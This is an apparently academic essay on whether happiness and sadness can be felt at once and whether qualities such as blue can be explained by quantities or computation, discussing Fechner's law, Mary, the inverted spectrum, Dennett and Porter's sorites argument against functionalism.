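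### Holding down both buttons

If someone says yes to "happy" and then yes to "sad" a few seconds later, the two feelings may not have overlapped. The person may have switched between them, an explanation with a long history. Early in the history of experimental psychology, Kellogg showed people pleasant and unpleasant pictures in quick succession, such as a cat and a surgical operation, and concluded that two opposite streams of feeling could run side by side until one became much stronger. Young soon objected that the participants were confusing a thought about emotion with an emotion. In a suggestive animal case, rats that drank a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine rapidly alternated between the facial movements for "good" and "bad".

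Larsen and McGraw (2011) recorded feelings as they happened. *Eliciting mixed emotions* (Berrios, Totterdell and Kellett, 2015) describes the method, in which a participant holds down one button for as long as one feeling lasts and another for as long as its opposite lasts. Researchers then add up the time both buttons were down. In one of Larsen and McGraw's experiments, people reported feeling happy and sad at the same time while watching a clip from *Life Is Beautiful*.

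Larsen and other colleagues found the same with smaller emotions. A gambler who wins five dollars but could have won nine has a disappointing win, and one who loses five but could have lost nine has a relieving loss. On a single scale, people rate such outcomes near the middle. When they had one button for feeling good and another for feeling bad, they reported both feelings at the same time.

A weakness of this method is that someone absorbed in a film can forget to let go of a button. Larsen and Green dealt with this by cueing people to report only occasionally. People still spent more time pressing both buttons during bittersweet scenes than during others.

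These results make slow vacillation unlikely as a general explanation. If a viewer were happy for four seconds and then sad for four, the button presses should show it. But the results can't rule out a switch several times a second, which is too fast for anyone to track by pressing buttons. Vaccaro describes the one-scale view as committed to a vacillation "too quick to subjectively perceive".

At that speed, however, the account becomes ambiguous. The experience itself could flicker without people noticing, or something in the brain could flicker while people experience both feelings together, just as an audience sees smooth movement when a film projector shows 24 still pictures a second. Only the first reading is consistent with the claim that happiness and sadness exclude each other in experience. Supporters of the evaluative space model readily accept the second. Berrios and colleagues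 report that these supporters think quick alternation between good and bad things can keep both systems active.

### Mixed feelings or mixed judgements?

Russell offered another reply in 2017, according to *The CODA Model*, a review of theories about emotion and music. He suggested that people who report mixed emotions are making several judgements about how pleasant things are. A listener might love the sound of a song and dislike its message. The listener's overall feeling could still be a single point on the map, just as someone can judge a restaurant's food good and its service bad while in one mood. Patricia Greenspan similarly argued that seemingly mixed emotions are separate emotions about separate events.

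The actress who lost the part fits this description well, since she was happy about her friend's success and sad about her own failure. It is less clear why having different objects would stop the two feelings from occurring together. She has one mind, so if she feels happy about one thing and sad about another at the same moment, she feels both happy and sad at once. To deny this, Russell needs the stronger claim that at least one of her answers reports only a judgement, with no matching feeling.

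Berrios and colleagues answer with a study by Hunter and others that used music with conflicting features, such as a fast tempo, which tends to sound happy, and a minor key, which tends to sound sad. Although each piece of music is one object, listeners reported more happiness and sadness together than they did for music without the conflict. But tempo and key are two features, and a listener can judge each of them. The experiment shows that mixed reports don't require two events, but it can't show whether listeners felt both emotions or only recognised them in the music.

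Pleasantness might be a single scale, so that a feeling as a whole has one degree of it, even though happiness and sadness can both contribute to that feeling. A sad song that someone loves could be mildly pleasant overall. This compromise would keep much of the circumplex but give up the claim that anyone who is happy is not sad.

### Sixty-three experiments together

Berrios and colleagues searched for every experiment that had tried to produce mixed emotions. They found 826 articles and theses, but only 35 articles had usable results, from 63 experiments with 7,157 participants. They expressed each result as an effect size, the difference between the emotional and comparison conditions in units of how much people typically vary. An effect of 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

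The average effect was 0.77 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.68 to 0.87). The average was 0.51 in an earlier analysis of attempts to produce emotions of any kind, so mixed emotions seem to be no harder to produce than others. The effect did not depend reliably on the pair of emotions. It was 0.77 for happiness with sadness, 0.53 for hope with fear, and 1.07 for disgust with amusement, though some pairs appeared in only a few experiments. Berrios and colleagues conclude that mixed emotions are a robust experience and not an artefact of measurement.

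That conclusion is stronger than the average supports. People reliably report more mixed emotion after a bittersweet film than after a neutral one, but a report of mixed emotion means different things in different experiments. Over half of the experiments used the "minimum index", which takes the lower of two ratings. A person who rates happiness 4 and sadness 2 scores 2, and someone who rates sadness zero scores zero. The index is a sensible measure of strength, but it is the same whether the two feelings overlapped or alternated. Berrios and colleagues classified only eight experiments as using continuous reports, the method designed to detect overlap, and their effects ranged from 0.14 to 2.39.

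Some of the figures also look wrong. The analysis lists an effect of just 0.18 for Larsen and McGraw's first film-clip experiment, which compared 22 people with 25 others. A difference that small between groups of that size could easily arise by chance, yet the same article describes the experiment as demonstrating that people felt happiness and sadness together. It also enters 177 people in each group of the 2001 film study, which had 177 in total. Errors like these would not overturn an average across 63 experiments, but they make it unwise to rely on the few that used continuous reports.

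### A bittersweet film in the scanner

If bittersweetness is a state of its own, it might have a steady pattern of brain activity that differs from those for happiness and sadness. On a rival view, which *Mixed emotions to social situations* (2023) calls the differentiation account, the pattern for a mixed emotion should be the same as that for one of its two parts.

Anthony Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) scanned the brains of 27 people while they watched *One Small Step*, an animated short about a girl who wants to become an astronaut and her father, who supports her and dies. Afterwards they watched it again and marked when they had felt positive, negative or mixed. The researchers analysed the scans with hidden Markov models, a statistical method that divides a recording into stretches with a fairly stable pattern and estimates when each one ends. In several brain regions, the changes from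 one pattern to the next lined up with when people said a new feeling had begun.

In the insula, which is involved in sensing the body, positive and negative feelings each had their own consistent pattern, but mixed feelings did not. In the anterior cingulate and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, both towards the front of the brain, mixed feelings had a consistent pattern too. Vaccaro writes in PsyPost's *neuroscience is exploring how your brain lets you experience two opposite feelings* that mixed feelings had no consistent pattern in the amygdala, which plays an important part in quick emotional responses.

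This fits a proposal Vaccaro made in 2020, which the Society for Affective Science's *Issue 6* summarises. The brain might produce mixed feelings by alternating rapidly between positive and negative ones, or by processing both simultaneously at different levels. Lower regions might handle good and bad feelings separately while higher regions combine them, so more than one account could be partly right, each about different parts of the same brain.

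The study counts against the idea that a mixed state is simply one of its parts, at least in those frontal regions, and against slow vacillation between feelings. It doesn't distinguish between rapid switching, two simultaneous feelings and a blend. Functional MRI follows changes in blood oxygen that take several seconds. If a viewer's brain switched between happy and sad activity five times a second, the scanner would blur the two into a steady average, which could easily look like a third pattern. Two simultaneous feelings or a blend would also produce a pattern different from either feeling alone. People also marked their feelings on a second viewing, when they already knew that the father would die. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, cautioned that the work still needed replication.

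The broader imaging literature also does not settle whether the brain has one scale or two. *Expected Valence Predicts Choice in a Recurrent Decision Task* describes a meta-analysis that compared three ideas: a single system that rises and falls with pleasantness, two independent systems for good and bad, and a flexible set of regions that respond to both. The evidence clearly favoured the flexible set and was weak for the other two.

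### Orange and a chord

Colour and music offer two models of a mixture. When red and green lights combine to make an orange spot, no part of the spot is red, and viewers can't learn to see the two lights in it. Each of the eye's three types of cone adds up light from a wide range of wavelengths, so the information about which lights were combined is lost. Orange may look reddish and yellowish, but a person can't attend to the redness and let the yellowness fade into the background.

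In hearing, by contrast, different places along the inner ear respond best to different frequencies, so two notes played together remain partly separate. With practice, a listener can follow the middle note of a chord. The notes can also vary independently in loudness, which makes a chord a good model for two feelings of unequal strength.

A chord contains separate notes, but it also has a character that depends on all of them together. If a pianist plays C, E and G and then lowers the E by a semitone, the chord changes from major to minor, and many listeners hear it as sadder, although none of the three notes is minor by itself. The analogy suggests that the accounts of bittersweetness needn't all compete. A graduate could have two feelings and also, because of how they combine, an overall feeling that neither would produce alone.

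Berrios and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind. They set aside Carroll Izard's idea that basic emotions mix into new ones, like paints on a palette, because they were interested in two emotions that occur together. Yet they also say that a mixed feeling is a distinct experience, more than the sum of its emotions. Both claims fit a chord quite well, since its notes can still be heard in the new sound they make together, but the claims are hard to reconcile if emotions mix like paint.

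Bittersweet moments may not all be of one kind. The actress can probably attend to her pleasure for her friend and then to her own disappointment, as a listener can attend to one note of a chord and then another. Someone overcome by an old song may find no separate parts in the feeling, which would make it more like seeing orange. None of the experiments asked people whether they could pick out the parts. That question would distinguish a chord from a blend more directly than asking whether they felt both emotions.

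Colour is an imperfect model for bittersweet feelings because red and yellow are neighbours on the hue circle, while happiness and sadness are supposed to be opposites. If happiness and sadness cancelled each other out as red and green do, adding sadness to a happy occasion should have made people feel neutral, but graduates reported more of both feelings.

### What the absolutist can keep

An absolutist can accept all these findings and point out that the note E is still an E when it is part of a chord. On this view, a graduate's happiness and sadness are each a definite feeling of a definite strength. If the graduate has one blended feeling instead, the absolutist can say that it is still a particular feeling, with a particular proportion of sweet to bitter. This is Porter's claim that a quale is always a particular quale, applied to emotions.

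The reply can be made whichever of the four accounts is right, so research on mixed emotions neither undermines nor supports it. People's own reports are little help either. *Individual differences in feelings of certainty surrounding mixed emotions* (also a chapter of Vaccaro's dissertation) includes a study of 1,237 ratings from 311 people, in which more mixed feelings went with less certainty about what the person felt. In one of its models, each extra point of negative feeling changed certainty by 0.43 minus 0.12 times the level of positive feeling, so more negative feeling went with more certainty when positive feeling was below about 3.6 and less certainty when it was above.

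The absolutist will say that these people answer uncertainly because they can't read their exact feelings well, while others will say that the feelings themselves are unclear. The uncertain answers fit both explanations, so the absolutist needs another reason to believe that feelings are exact.

The idea that a feeling is either present or absent also survives. Larsen and colleagues made people answer yes or no before rating a feeling's strength, so nobody could reply that there was no fact about whether they were sad. This was the right choice for testing Russell's claim, but it doesn't settle whether there are borderline cases. A row of feelings could run from pure joy through bittersweetness to pure grief, and at some point "happy" would stop being a good description. As with turquoise, it might be that only the word is vague and every feeling in the row is definite.

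The absolutist probably has to give up the idea that each quality fills the whole of experience and shuts out its opposite. The continuous reports make this idea hard to defend for happiness and sadness, unless experience switches between the two too fast for anyone to notice. The idea was never very plausible in general, because people can smell coffee while they look at the sky. Giving it up for emotions doesn't commit anybody to the same view of colour, since people still can't easily picture a patch that looks both blue and yellow all over.

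The claim that a quality is intrinsic is harder to defend. A graduate's sadness may feel different from a mourner's, even when it is equally strong. It may be a different variety of sadness, as navy and sky blue are varieties of blue, or it may be the same sadness accompanied by different feelings. But if the graduate's happiness helps make the sadness feel the way it does, then what the sadness is like depends partly on its relations to the rest of the experience. No experiment on mixed emotions has tested this, and it is no easier to say whether a note in a chord is exactly the same experience as the note alone.

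## Can a quality be explained in terms of quantities?

Asking graduates to rate their happiness from 0 to 7 treats a feeling as something that has an amount. In 1860 the German physicist Gustav Fechner tried to state exactly how such amounts depend on the physical world. He built on a finding by Ernst Weber, that the smallest increase people notice in a stimulus is roughly a fixed fraction of what is already there. Someone who can only just notice one extra candle among ten would need about ten extra among a hundred. Fechner added the assumption that every just noticeable difference increases the sensation by the same amount. Together these lead to Fechner's law:

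S = k log(I/I₀)

Here, I is the physical intensity of the stimulus, I₀ is the weakest intensity a person can detect, and S is the strength of the sensation. The constant k depends on the sense and the units.

Suppose that people notice a change in a light only when it gets at least 10 per cent stronger. Starting from I₀, each noticeable step multiplies the intensity by 1.1. If each step counts as one unit of sensation, k is about 24.2 (using logarithms to base 10), and the law gives these values:

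| Intensity, as a multiple of I₀ | Strength of sensation, in noticeable steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 24.2 |
| 100 | 48.3 |
| 200 | 55.6 |
| 1,000 | 72.5 |

Increasing the light from 100 to 200 adds 7.3 steps. Increasing it from 1 to 2 would also add 7.3, although that is a hundredth as much extra light.

In 1957 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens defended a different law, S = kIᵃ, in which the exponent a depends on the kind of sensation. If a is one-third, eight times as much light always looks twice as bright, whereas under Fechner's law, with the figures above, it always adds about 22 steps. More light looks brighter under both laws, but by different amounts, and it isn't obvious what would make either law right.

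### Is a strong sensation made of weak ones?

A sensation doesn't seem to divide into smaller sensations the way ten grams of sugar divide into two five-gram portions. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James objected to Fechner that the feeling of pink is not a portion of the feeling of scarlet, and that the light of an electric arc doesn't seem to contain a candle's light.

The French philosopher Henri Bergson developed the objection at length in *Time and Free Will*. He argued that people understand what makes one number or body greater than another because the greater contains the smaller, but nobody can lay one sensation over another to compare their sizes. He also denied that sensations could get their quantities from their physical causes. People know, without measuring the causes, that losing a tooth hurts more than losing a hair. More may well happen in the brain during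 the worse pain, but the person feels the pain, not the brain activity.

Bergson thought that when we say a feeling has grown stronger, it has become a different feeling. A faint desire is at first isolated from the rest of a person's life, but by the time it becomes a passion, it has changed how everything else looks to them. Bergson called this "a change of quality rather than of magnitude", whereas common sense describes it as one desire growing. Yet he also explained great joy partly by how many of the day's impressions it affects, which is a quantity, though not a quantity of joy.

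A century earlier, in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Immanuel Kant had claimed that every sensation has a degree. He held that people understand extensive magnitudes, such as length, as built up from parts, but take in intensive magnitudes all at once. Intensive magnitudes can shrink towards nothing, and Kant thought that for any red, however weak, a weaker one is possible. So he could agree that a strong sensation isn't made up of weak ones and still call its strength a magnitude.

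Bergson regarded intensive magnitude as an evasion. He asked how anyone could know that a series of sensations is increasing and not decreasing if none of them contains another. We can tell with loudness because a note that keeps getting quieter approaches silence, so the quiet end of the series is the end next to silence. A quantity also doesn't need parts in Bergson's sense. Temperature is a quantity, but pouring together two buckets of water at 20 degrees doesn't make a bucket at 40 degrees. James and Bergson were probably right that strong sensations don't contain weak ones, but this doesn't show that sensations have no degrees. Degrees also don't require Kant's stronger claim that there is always a weaker red, since they might have a smallest step, as Goodman's shades do.

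### Order, equal steps and ratios

How much a number can report about a sensation depends on how sensations compare with one another.

| What the numbers report | What must be true of the sensations | A physical example |
|---|---|---|
| **Order** | Of any two, one is at least as strong as the other, and if A is stronger than B and B than C, then A is stronger than C | The hardness of minerals, ranked by which scratches which |
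| **Equal steps** | The gaps between them can also be compared, and equal gaps put end to end make equal larger gaps | Temperature in degrees Celsius |
| **Ratios** | There is also a true zero, and "twice as strong" has a definite meaning | Mass |

If only the order is real, the numbers 1, 5 and 100 describe three sounds as well as 1, 2 and 3 do. If the sizes of the steps between them are also real, we can still choose any zero and unit, which is why 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10. If the ratios are real too, we can choose only the unit.

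Fechner's table starts from zero at the threshold and rises in equal steps. Taken literally, it implies that a light at 100 times the threshold looks twice as strong as one at 10 times. This depends on his assumption that all just noticeable differences are equally large in experience. Counting them can't test that assumption, because a just noticeable difference shows that people can tell two lights apart, not how different the lights look. Researchers can instead ask people to pick a grey halfway between two others, or a sound twice as loud as another. If the answers are consistent, researchers have good reason to use a scale with steps or ratios, but the evidence for it is then people's comparisons.

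Loudness and brightness therefore have at least a rough order, and may have more structure. But even the best scale of loudness would only show how sounds compare with one another in loudness.

### The argument that numbers leave out blue

Some philosophers think that this limit applies to every scientific description, and that it rules out a computational account of experience. Their argument goes roughly like this:

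1. A complete physical or computational description of a system contains only quantities and relations.
2. What blue is like is neither a quantity nor a relation, nor any combination of them.
3. So no such description includes what blue is like.
4. A computation has only the features that its description includes.
5. So no computation contains blue.

The division between quality and quantity goes back at least to Galileo, who claimed in 1623 that tastes, smells and colours "reside only in the consciousness" (quoted in Sundström, 2014, *Two types of qualia theory*). His claim left physics with size, shape, place and motion, which mathematics can describe.

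Marcus Arvan presents the argument for general readers in an essay for the John Templeton Foundation. He writes that red light has a wavelength of 665 nanometres, but the experience of red doesn't look like 665 nanometres. He argues that people can write any function in a book, from 1 + 1 = 2 to the workings of the brain, but nobody can write down what red looks like. He concludes that experiences, the data on which all science rests, count against functionalism.

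Arvan dismisses functionalism too quickly. Functionalists don't think that an experience resembles a wavelength, which is a property of the light. Arvan also shifts between two meanings of "function". Addition is a function in the mathematical sense, a rule that assigns an output to each input, whereas functionalists mean the role a state plays. Arvan could fairly answer that a book about the role red plays would also leave out how red looks.

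Le gives a more careful reason in *The Quantification Horizon Theory of Consciousness*, arguing that a number can stand for something in only two ways. It can be a name, in which case any other number would do as well. If someone calls deep blue 7 and light blue 31, the number 7 corresponds to nothing in the look of deep blue. Or it can be a measurement, in which case arithmetic on it is meaningful, as in "twice as long". But a measurement expresses how one thing relates to others. Neither kind of number expresses what blue is in itself.

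This is persuasive if blue is something in itself, apart from its relations, which Le explicitly assumes. Two famous thought experiments are supposed to show that this assumption is true.

### Mary leaves the room

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about light, eyes and brains. When she first sees something red, it seems obvious that she learns what red looks like. But she already knew all the physical facts, so what she learns would have to be a fact of another kind.

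Many physicalists reply that Mary gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. Someone may know all morning that a meeting starts at noon, then look at a clock and realise that it starts now. They have discovered something without learning a new fact about the schedule. Similarly, Mary might be recognising from the inside a brain state that she had described from the outside. Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, complains that people who rely on the Mary argument are "strikingly evasive" about what she is supposed to learn. *A Role for Qualia* mentions that Jackson himself later changed his mind about qualia.

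Le accepts that a brain's physical state might determine exactly which colour a person sees. Mary could then predict what would happen to her, but no description would convey how the colour looks. *Structure & Quality* (Williams, 2025) offers a simple model of qualities that depend on structure in this way. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Williams adds a rule that colours a cell redder if it has many neighbours and bluer if it has few. The pattern determines every colour, but the colours don't affect how the pattern develops, so it would develop the same way in black and white.

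Whatever Mary learns, her story is weak evidence against computational accounts. In the room she has a description of a brain that sees red, but her own brain isn't in that state. On a computational account, seeing red requires carrying out the computation, not just knowing about it. Mary is therefore missing something until she sees red or alters her brain.

### The same traffic light

The inverted spectrum, which goes back to John Locke in 1690, is a more direct challenge. In Rapaport's version, two people look at a traffic light whose top lamp is on. Both call it red, say it is the colour of a fire engine, and distinguish it from the green lamp below. Yet the top lamp might look to one of them the way the bottom lamp looks to the other. If this is possible even when they behave identically and their brains perform the same computations, then the computation doesn't determine the quality.

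A rearrangement of colours can go undetected only if it leaves all the relations between them unchanged. Le illustrates this with four imaginary qualities at the corners of a square, and four brain states arranged in the same way. There are eight ways to match the qualities to the states that keep neighbours next to each other (four rotations and four reflections). If researchers knew for certain which state matched one of the qualities, only two of the eight would remain. Knowing the match for a neighbouring quality as well would leave just one.

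Real colours are less regular than a square. The most vivid yellows are light, while the most vivid blues are fairly dark. Someone who saw vivid yellow and vivid blue swapped would judge a cornflower to be more like white paper than a lemon is, and other people could find this out by asking.

Rosenthal thinks that irregularities of this kind rule out undetectable inversion for every known sense, and that if a range of qualities were symmetrical, a creature couldn't tell the two sides apart. The second claim seems to be a mistake, because the left and right corners of a square are mirror images and a creature could still distinguish them by comparing them directly. The irregularity of real colours is a better argument, but it only prevents a person's colours from changing places with one another. Rapaport points out that the problem requires only that two people's qualities differ. One of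 them might see colours that nobody else has ever seen, related to one another in the same irregular way as everyone else's. Physical measurements don't rule out such a person, and people disagree about whether the case is really possible or only seems to be.

### Blue as a place on a map

On Rosenthal's theory, a person can tell stimuli apart only by being in mental states that differ as the stimuli do. He calls the properties of those states that make this possible mental qualities. Researchers can find the smallest differences a person can detect and use them to build a quality space, a map that places each colour relative to all the others. Rosenthal holds that a quality's position on this map determines which quality it is. If he is right, blue's relations to other colours determine what it is like, and the second step of the argument is false.

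On his view, these qualities can also occur unconsciously. People who report that they didn't see a masked colour can guess it with more than 80 per cent accuracy. In an experiment by Diana Raffman, people looked at neighbouring patches whose wavelengths increased in steps too small to notice. Whenever they judged two patches to be the same, they adjusted the colour of a disc to match them. Their settings shifted fairly steadily with the wavelengths, so their visual systems registered differences they couldn't consciously see.

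But a theory of unconscious qualities doesn't yet explain what it is like to see blue. Rosenthal therefore adds a higher-order theory, in which a quality is conscious only if the person is aware of it, and this awareness can misrepresent the quality. In work by John Grimes, 18 per cent of people missed a large change from green to red that happened while their eyes were moving. Rosenthal thinks that these people were in a red state that still seemed green to them. How a colour looks to someone therefore depends on the awareness, which he says also represents qualities by comparison, as more like some and less like others.

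Nothing in the theory obviously prevents a computer from having states with the right positions and some awareness of them. The usual objection is that relations need something to relate. Leeds can't be north of Sheffield unless both cities exist, and there is more to Leeds than being north of Sheffield. Rosenthal can answer that people who try to say what blue is like always end up comparing it with other colours. They do, and it would be odd if the comparisons had nothing to do with how blue looks. But this doesn't settle the matter, because defenders of intrinsic qualities also expect people to be unable to describe blue in any other way.

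Rapaport looks for a compromise in the philosophy of mathematics. Mathematicians can build the number 3 out of sets in more than one way, such as the set that contains 0, 1 and 2, or the set that contains only 2. Arithmetic works equally well with either, because all that matters about 3 is its place in the number series. Rapaport suggests that red is similarly a role in the workings of a mind, and that some physical state has to fill it, just as some set has to fill the role of 3.

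This would allow two people, or a person and a robot, to have different qualities in the same role. But the compromise may weaken computational accounts more than Rapaport intends, because if what fills the role affects how red looks, then what a system is made of matters to its experience, even when the computation is the same.

### The wine-tasting machine

Daniel Dennett thinks this effort is unnecessary. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) imagines a machine that takes in wine through a funnel and prints out a chemical analysis with tasting notes. It might beat human tasters on every test of accuracy and consistency, yet many people feel sure that it would still lack something human tasters have. Dennett says this extra thing is supposed to be impossible to describe, intrinsic, private and directly known to its owner. He says that experience has no properties that are special in these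 ways, though he grants that it has other properties.

One of Dennett's arguments uses a new version of the inverted spectrum. A person wakes up to find that the grass looks red and the sky yellow. A surgeon might have caused this by reversing the signals near the eye, which would presumably reverse the person's colour qualities. But the surgeon might instead have left those signals alone and reversed the connections to memory. The colour qualities would then be the same as before, and only the person's reactions to them would have changed. The person couldn't tell by introspection which operation had taken place. Dennett concludes that people don't have the direct knowledge of their own qualities that they are supposed to have.

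A defender of intrinsic qualities can concede that we don't know them directly and still insist that there is a fact about whether the colours changed. This is consistent but weakens the case for intrinsic qualities. Arvan treats the intrinsic look of red as part of the data of science. If people can be wrong about whether their colours have reversed overnight, they can also be wrong about whether those colours have an intrinsic nature, so the claim that they do needs more support than that it seems obvious.

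### A description of fire does not burn

Even if blue has an intrinsic nature, the argument still needs a step from what a description of a computation leaves out to what the computation itself lacks. Fire burns even though a description of it doesn't. Similarly, a computer might experience blue even if a description of the computer left blue out.

Le sees a difference between fire and pain. A fire's temperature is fully quantifiable, and people can report it without conveying any sensation. When people describe pain, they are trying to convey how it feels. This is a good reason to think that a numerical description of pain is incomplete. But we can't tell whether a system is in pain from the fact that a description of it is incomplete.

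A running computer is made of electronic parts in changing physical states, not numbers. Engineers use numbers to describe those states, as neuroscientists do with the firing of brain cells. If being describable with numbers ruled out experiences of blue, brains couldn't have them either. Arvan avoids this result by turning to views on which qualities such as redness are a basic part of nature that physics doesn't capture. But computers are part of nature too, so he needs his further claim that experience is analog to rule out experience in computers.

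The argument gives some reason to doubt computational accounts, which imply that any two systems carrying out the same computation have the same experience. If blue is an extra feature of matter, the computation might not determine whether it occurs. Someone who accepts this could still believe in a law of nature by which every system that carries out a certain computation sees blue, but they would have to give up explaining the look of blue in terms of quantities.

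### Three dice and a missing number

Le's theory also separates the claim that numbers leave out blue from the conclusion that machines can't experience it. Le proposes that a complete mathematical model of a system would give zero where there is nothing and a value where there is something measurable. Where there is a felt quality, the model would fail to give a value because some quantity that the system is trying to determine has no possible value. Let R(x) be the set of values that would meet the system's requirement in state x. If R(x) is empty, Le calls the state singular and conjectures that the system has an experience.

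Three dice show how such a set can be empty although no information is missing. Each number below appears on two faces of a die:

| Die | Numbers | Usually beats |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 4, 9 | B |
| **B** | 1, 6, 8 | C |
| **C** | 3, 5, 7 | A |

Each die beats the next in five out of nine equally likely pairings. Suppose a device has to rate the dice so that, in each pair, the die that usually wins has the higher rating. The ratings would have to satisfy a > b, b > c and c > a, which no three numbers can do. Human judgments of pitch can be circular in a similar way. In 1964 Roger Shepard constructed a ring of tones in which each sounds higher than the one before, so a listener who keeps going up arrives back at the start.

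Le doesn't think that dice are conscious, because they aren't trying to work anything out. Le conjectures that human experience occurs when the brain's comparisons form a loop like the dice's and the brain requires an answer that satisfies all of them. Le admits that nobody has shown why any such loop should be active while a person looks at a plain blue wall. The conjecture also relies on a loose analogy. Le acknowledges that a quality that no number can express is present, whereas a rating that no number can satisfy doesn't exist.

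Although Le starts from the premise that no number captures blue, this theory allows a machine of any material to have an experience if it keeps requiring values that its own comparisons make impossible. A machine that only simulated this process would not have an experience. Le expects today's language models to have none, because they compute each value once from earlier ones and never hold a result back until a set of comparisons agrees. These conclusions depend on being able to tell what a physical system itself requires, which Le regards as an unsolved problem.

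### Loudness without numbers

The argument from quality and quantity doesn't require blue to be all-or-nothing. Suppose Fechner's law were exactly right about loudness, with equal steps and a true zero. An engineer deaf from birth could calculate the loudness S of any sound and know when one sound was twice as loud as another, but would still seem not to know what loudness is like. If this ignorance is a reason to think numbers leave out the quality of blue, it is an equally good reason to think they leave out the quality of loudness, which plainly comes in degrees.

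In his essay, Arvan holds both that red is a quality no function can express and that red and orange come in continuous degrees. Le similarly gives a yes-or-no condition for whether an experience occurs, but allows its detail, its unity and the intensity of its qualities to vary.

Being all-or-nothing wouldn't prevent blue from being described mathematically either, since exact quantities are all-or-nothing too. People who say that blue can't come from computation because it isn't a quantity may mean one of two things. They may mean that numbers can't express what blue is in itself, which could be true even if blue appeared by imperceptible degrees. Or they may mean that blue is too definite to come from anything with vague boundaries, a claim for which Porter needs a separate argument.

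## If experience is all-or-nothing, can a computation produce it?

In a made-up example, Porter supposes that seeing a flash of red depends on a brain process in which many copies of some molecule take part, and he wants to know at what number of copies the red begins. He imagines 1,000 people, numbered from 1 to 1,000, each with as many copies taking part as their number. Person 1 doesn't see the flash and person 1,000 does, and he asks whether person 234 or person 569 does.

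Many people would answer that there is no exact threshold. Porter thinks this is absurd, because it implies that some people in the middle neither have the experience nor lack it. He calls this the "sorites problem for functionalist theories of qualia" and says he has never seen it in the philosophical literature, though Papineau and Antony had already written about how vagueness bears on the view that the mind is physical. The argument has six steps:

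1. According to functionalism, a person sees a flash of red if and only if their brain is in a certain functional state, which is a state that plays a certain part in how the brain works.
2. Functional states involve large numbers of particles, and some possible brains are borderline cases of any such state.
3. So if functionalism is true, there is no fact about whether a person with one of these brains sees red.
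4. But there is always a fact about whether a person sees red.
5. A functionalist could avoid the contradiction by giving the functional state an exact boundary, but any exact boundary would be arbitrary, and whether someone sees red can't depend on an arbitrary boundary.
6. So functionalism is false.

The argument applies to more than computers. In *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, Schwitzgebel separates three views. Bare functionalism holds that a mental state is whatever has the right causes and effects. Computational functionalism adds that the right computation is enough, and digital computational functionalism adds that the computation is digital. All three face Porter's problem, because there are also borderline cases of having the right causes and effects. Schwitzgebel writes that a robot whose subsystems handle objects, memories, grammar and its own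 bodily condition in roughly the human way is "probably close enough" to have a mind like ours, while a giant lookup table is probably too different. Porter wants to know exactly how similar to us a system must be.

### What a transistor can get away with

Computer engineers face the same kind of borderline case but can ignore it. Suppose a transistor holds 1,000 electrons when it stores a 1 and none when it stores a 0. With 569 electrons, it might behave unpredictably, and there might be no fact about which digit it is storing. Porter thinks this is harmless because calling the transistor's state a "1" only means that it will behave in a certain way under the conditions the computer is likely to encounter, so the computer works if its transistors almost never hold 569 electrons.

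He thinks experience is different because it belongs to the person who has it, whether or not anyone needs to predict that person's behaviour. A theory of experience therefore has to cover every physically possible brain, including ones that never exist. He sees baldness as more like the transistor's digit, a rough judgement that people make for their own purposes.

One critic asked why a functional state should be vague if it consists of exact physical facts such as distances and angles. Porter answered with an imaginary computer made of planetary systems that obey Newton's laws. Each system stores a 1 if a medium-sized body is orbiting a heavy one at a standard distance, and a 0 if that orbit is empty. To read the digit, another part of the computer sends in a very light probe. If the orbit is occupied, the probe swings round and comes back. Otherwise it flies straight through.

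A probe that turns through 180 degrees clearly gives a reading of 1, and one that turns through 179.999999 degrees should too. A probe that turns through only 90 degrees doesn't come back, so it can't count as a 1. The reading changes somewhere between these angles, but Newton's laws don't determine where. The receiving system doesn't settle the matter either, even though the probe either sets off the next stage of the calculation or doesn't. Some receivers would catch probes from a wide range of angles and others only from a narrow one, and whether a receiver has properly registered a probe is the same sort of question.

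This is a good example of how a computational description can be vague even when the physical facts are exact. It doesn't yet show that a description of experience can't be vague in the same way.

### A quality that runs from 0 to 1

Another critic replied that experiences don't feel all-or-nothing, and that the amount of pain or redness could be any real number between 0 and 1. Person 234 might then have 0.234 of a full flash of red and person 569 might have 0.569, so no single molecule would make the difference between red and no red.

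Porter answers that his argument still holds after this change. If person 569 has 0.569 of a flash, they have exactly that amount, so an exact rule must link each physical state to the amount of red it involves. Since he accepts that experiences may form a continuum, the rule needn't contain a sharp boundary, as long as it gives each physical state either a particular experience or none.

With this reply, Porter gives up the idea that the red must switch on at some number. He now needs only exactness, and an exact rule is easier to find than a non-arbitrary threshold. Suppose that 568 molecules are firmly attached to their targets and one is half detached. A rule that counts attached molecules has to treat the last one as either attached or detached, which is arbitrary. A different rule could avoid that choice by letting each molecule contribute in proportion to how firmly it is attached.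 The half-detached one would then add half as much as each of the others, and the total would be 0.5685.

Many large-scale quantities are exact. A swarm of a billion particles has an exact centre of mass, even though moving one particle hardly changes it. Only some large-scale descriptions are vague, though Porter often treats "large-scale" and "vague" as if they went together. Someone would still have to explain why the amount of red depends on how firmly the molecules are attached and not, for example, on the square of that. Physicists choose between such formulas by measuring, but here the only measurements would be people's reports of what they see.

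The bottom of the scale is a harder case. Porter asks whether a very weak quality is partway between having an experience and not having one, or a faint version of something that is fully there. If it is fully there, we still have to explain where it begins.

The critic who asked about distances and angles prefers the bridge and compares it to a network of towns and roads (in mathematics, a graph). A network is connected if a driver can get from any town to any other. It is highly connected if there are many alternative routes, and barely connected if closing a single road would split it in two. Although connection comes in degrees, the boundary between connected and unconnected networks is sharp and not arbitrary. If having an experience is a structural property of this kind, it could come in degrees and still have a natural starting point.

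Porter gives similar examples. A line either closes into a loop or doesn't, and no topological property corresponds to being almost closed. He even suggests that an embryo could gain the capacity for experience when a first synapse joins two separate systems of nerve cells, because certain computations become possible only then. This is odd, since it gives functionalists the kind of natural boundary he says they lack. However, a synapse takes time to form, so there are borderline cases in which the two systems are neither clearly connected nor clearly separate, unlike two towns in a diagram, which either have a road between them or don't.

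### Is anything vague in itself?

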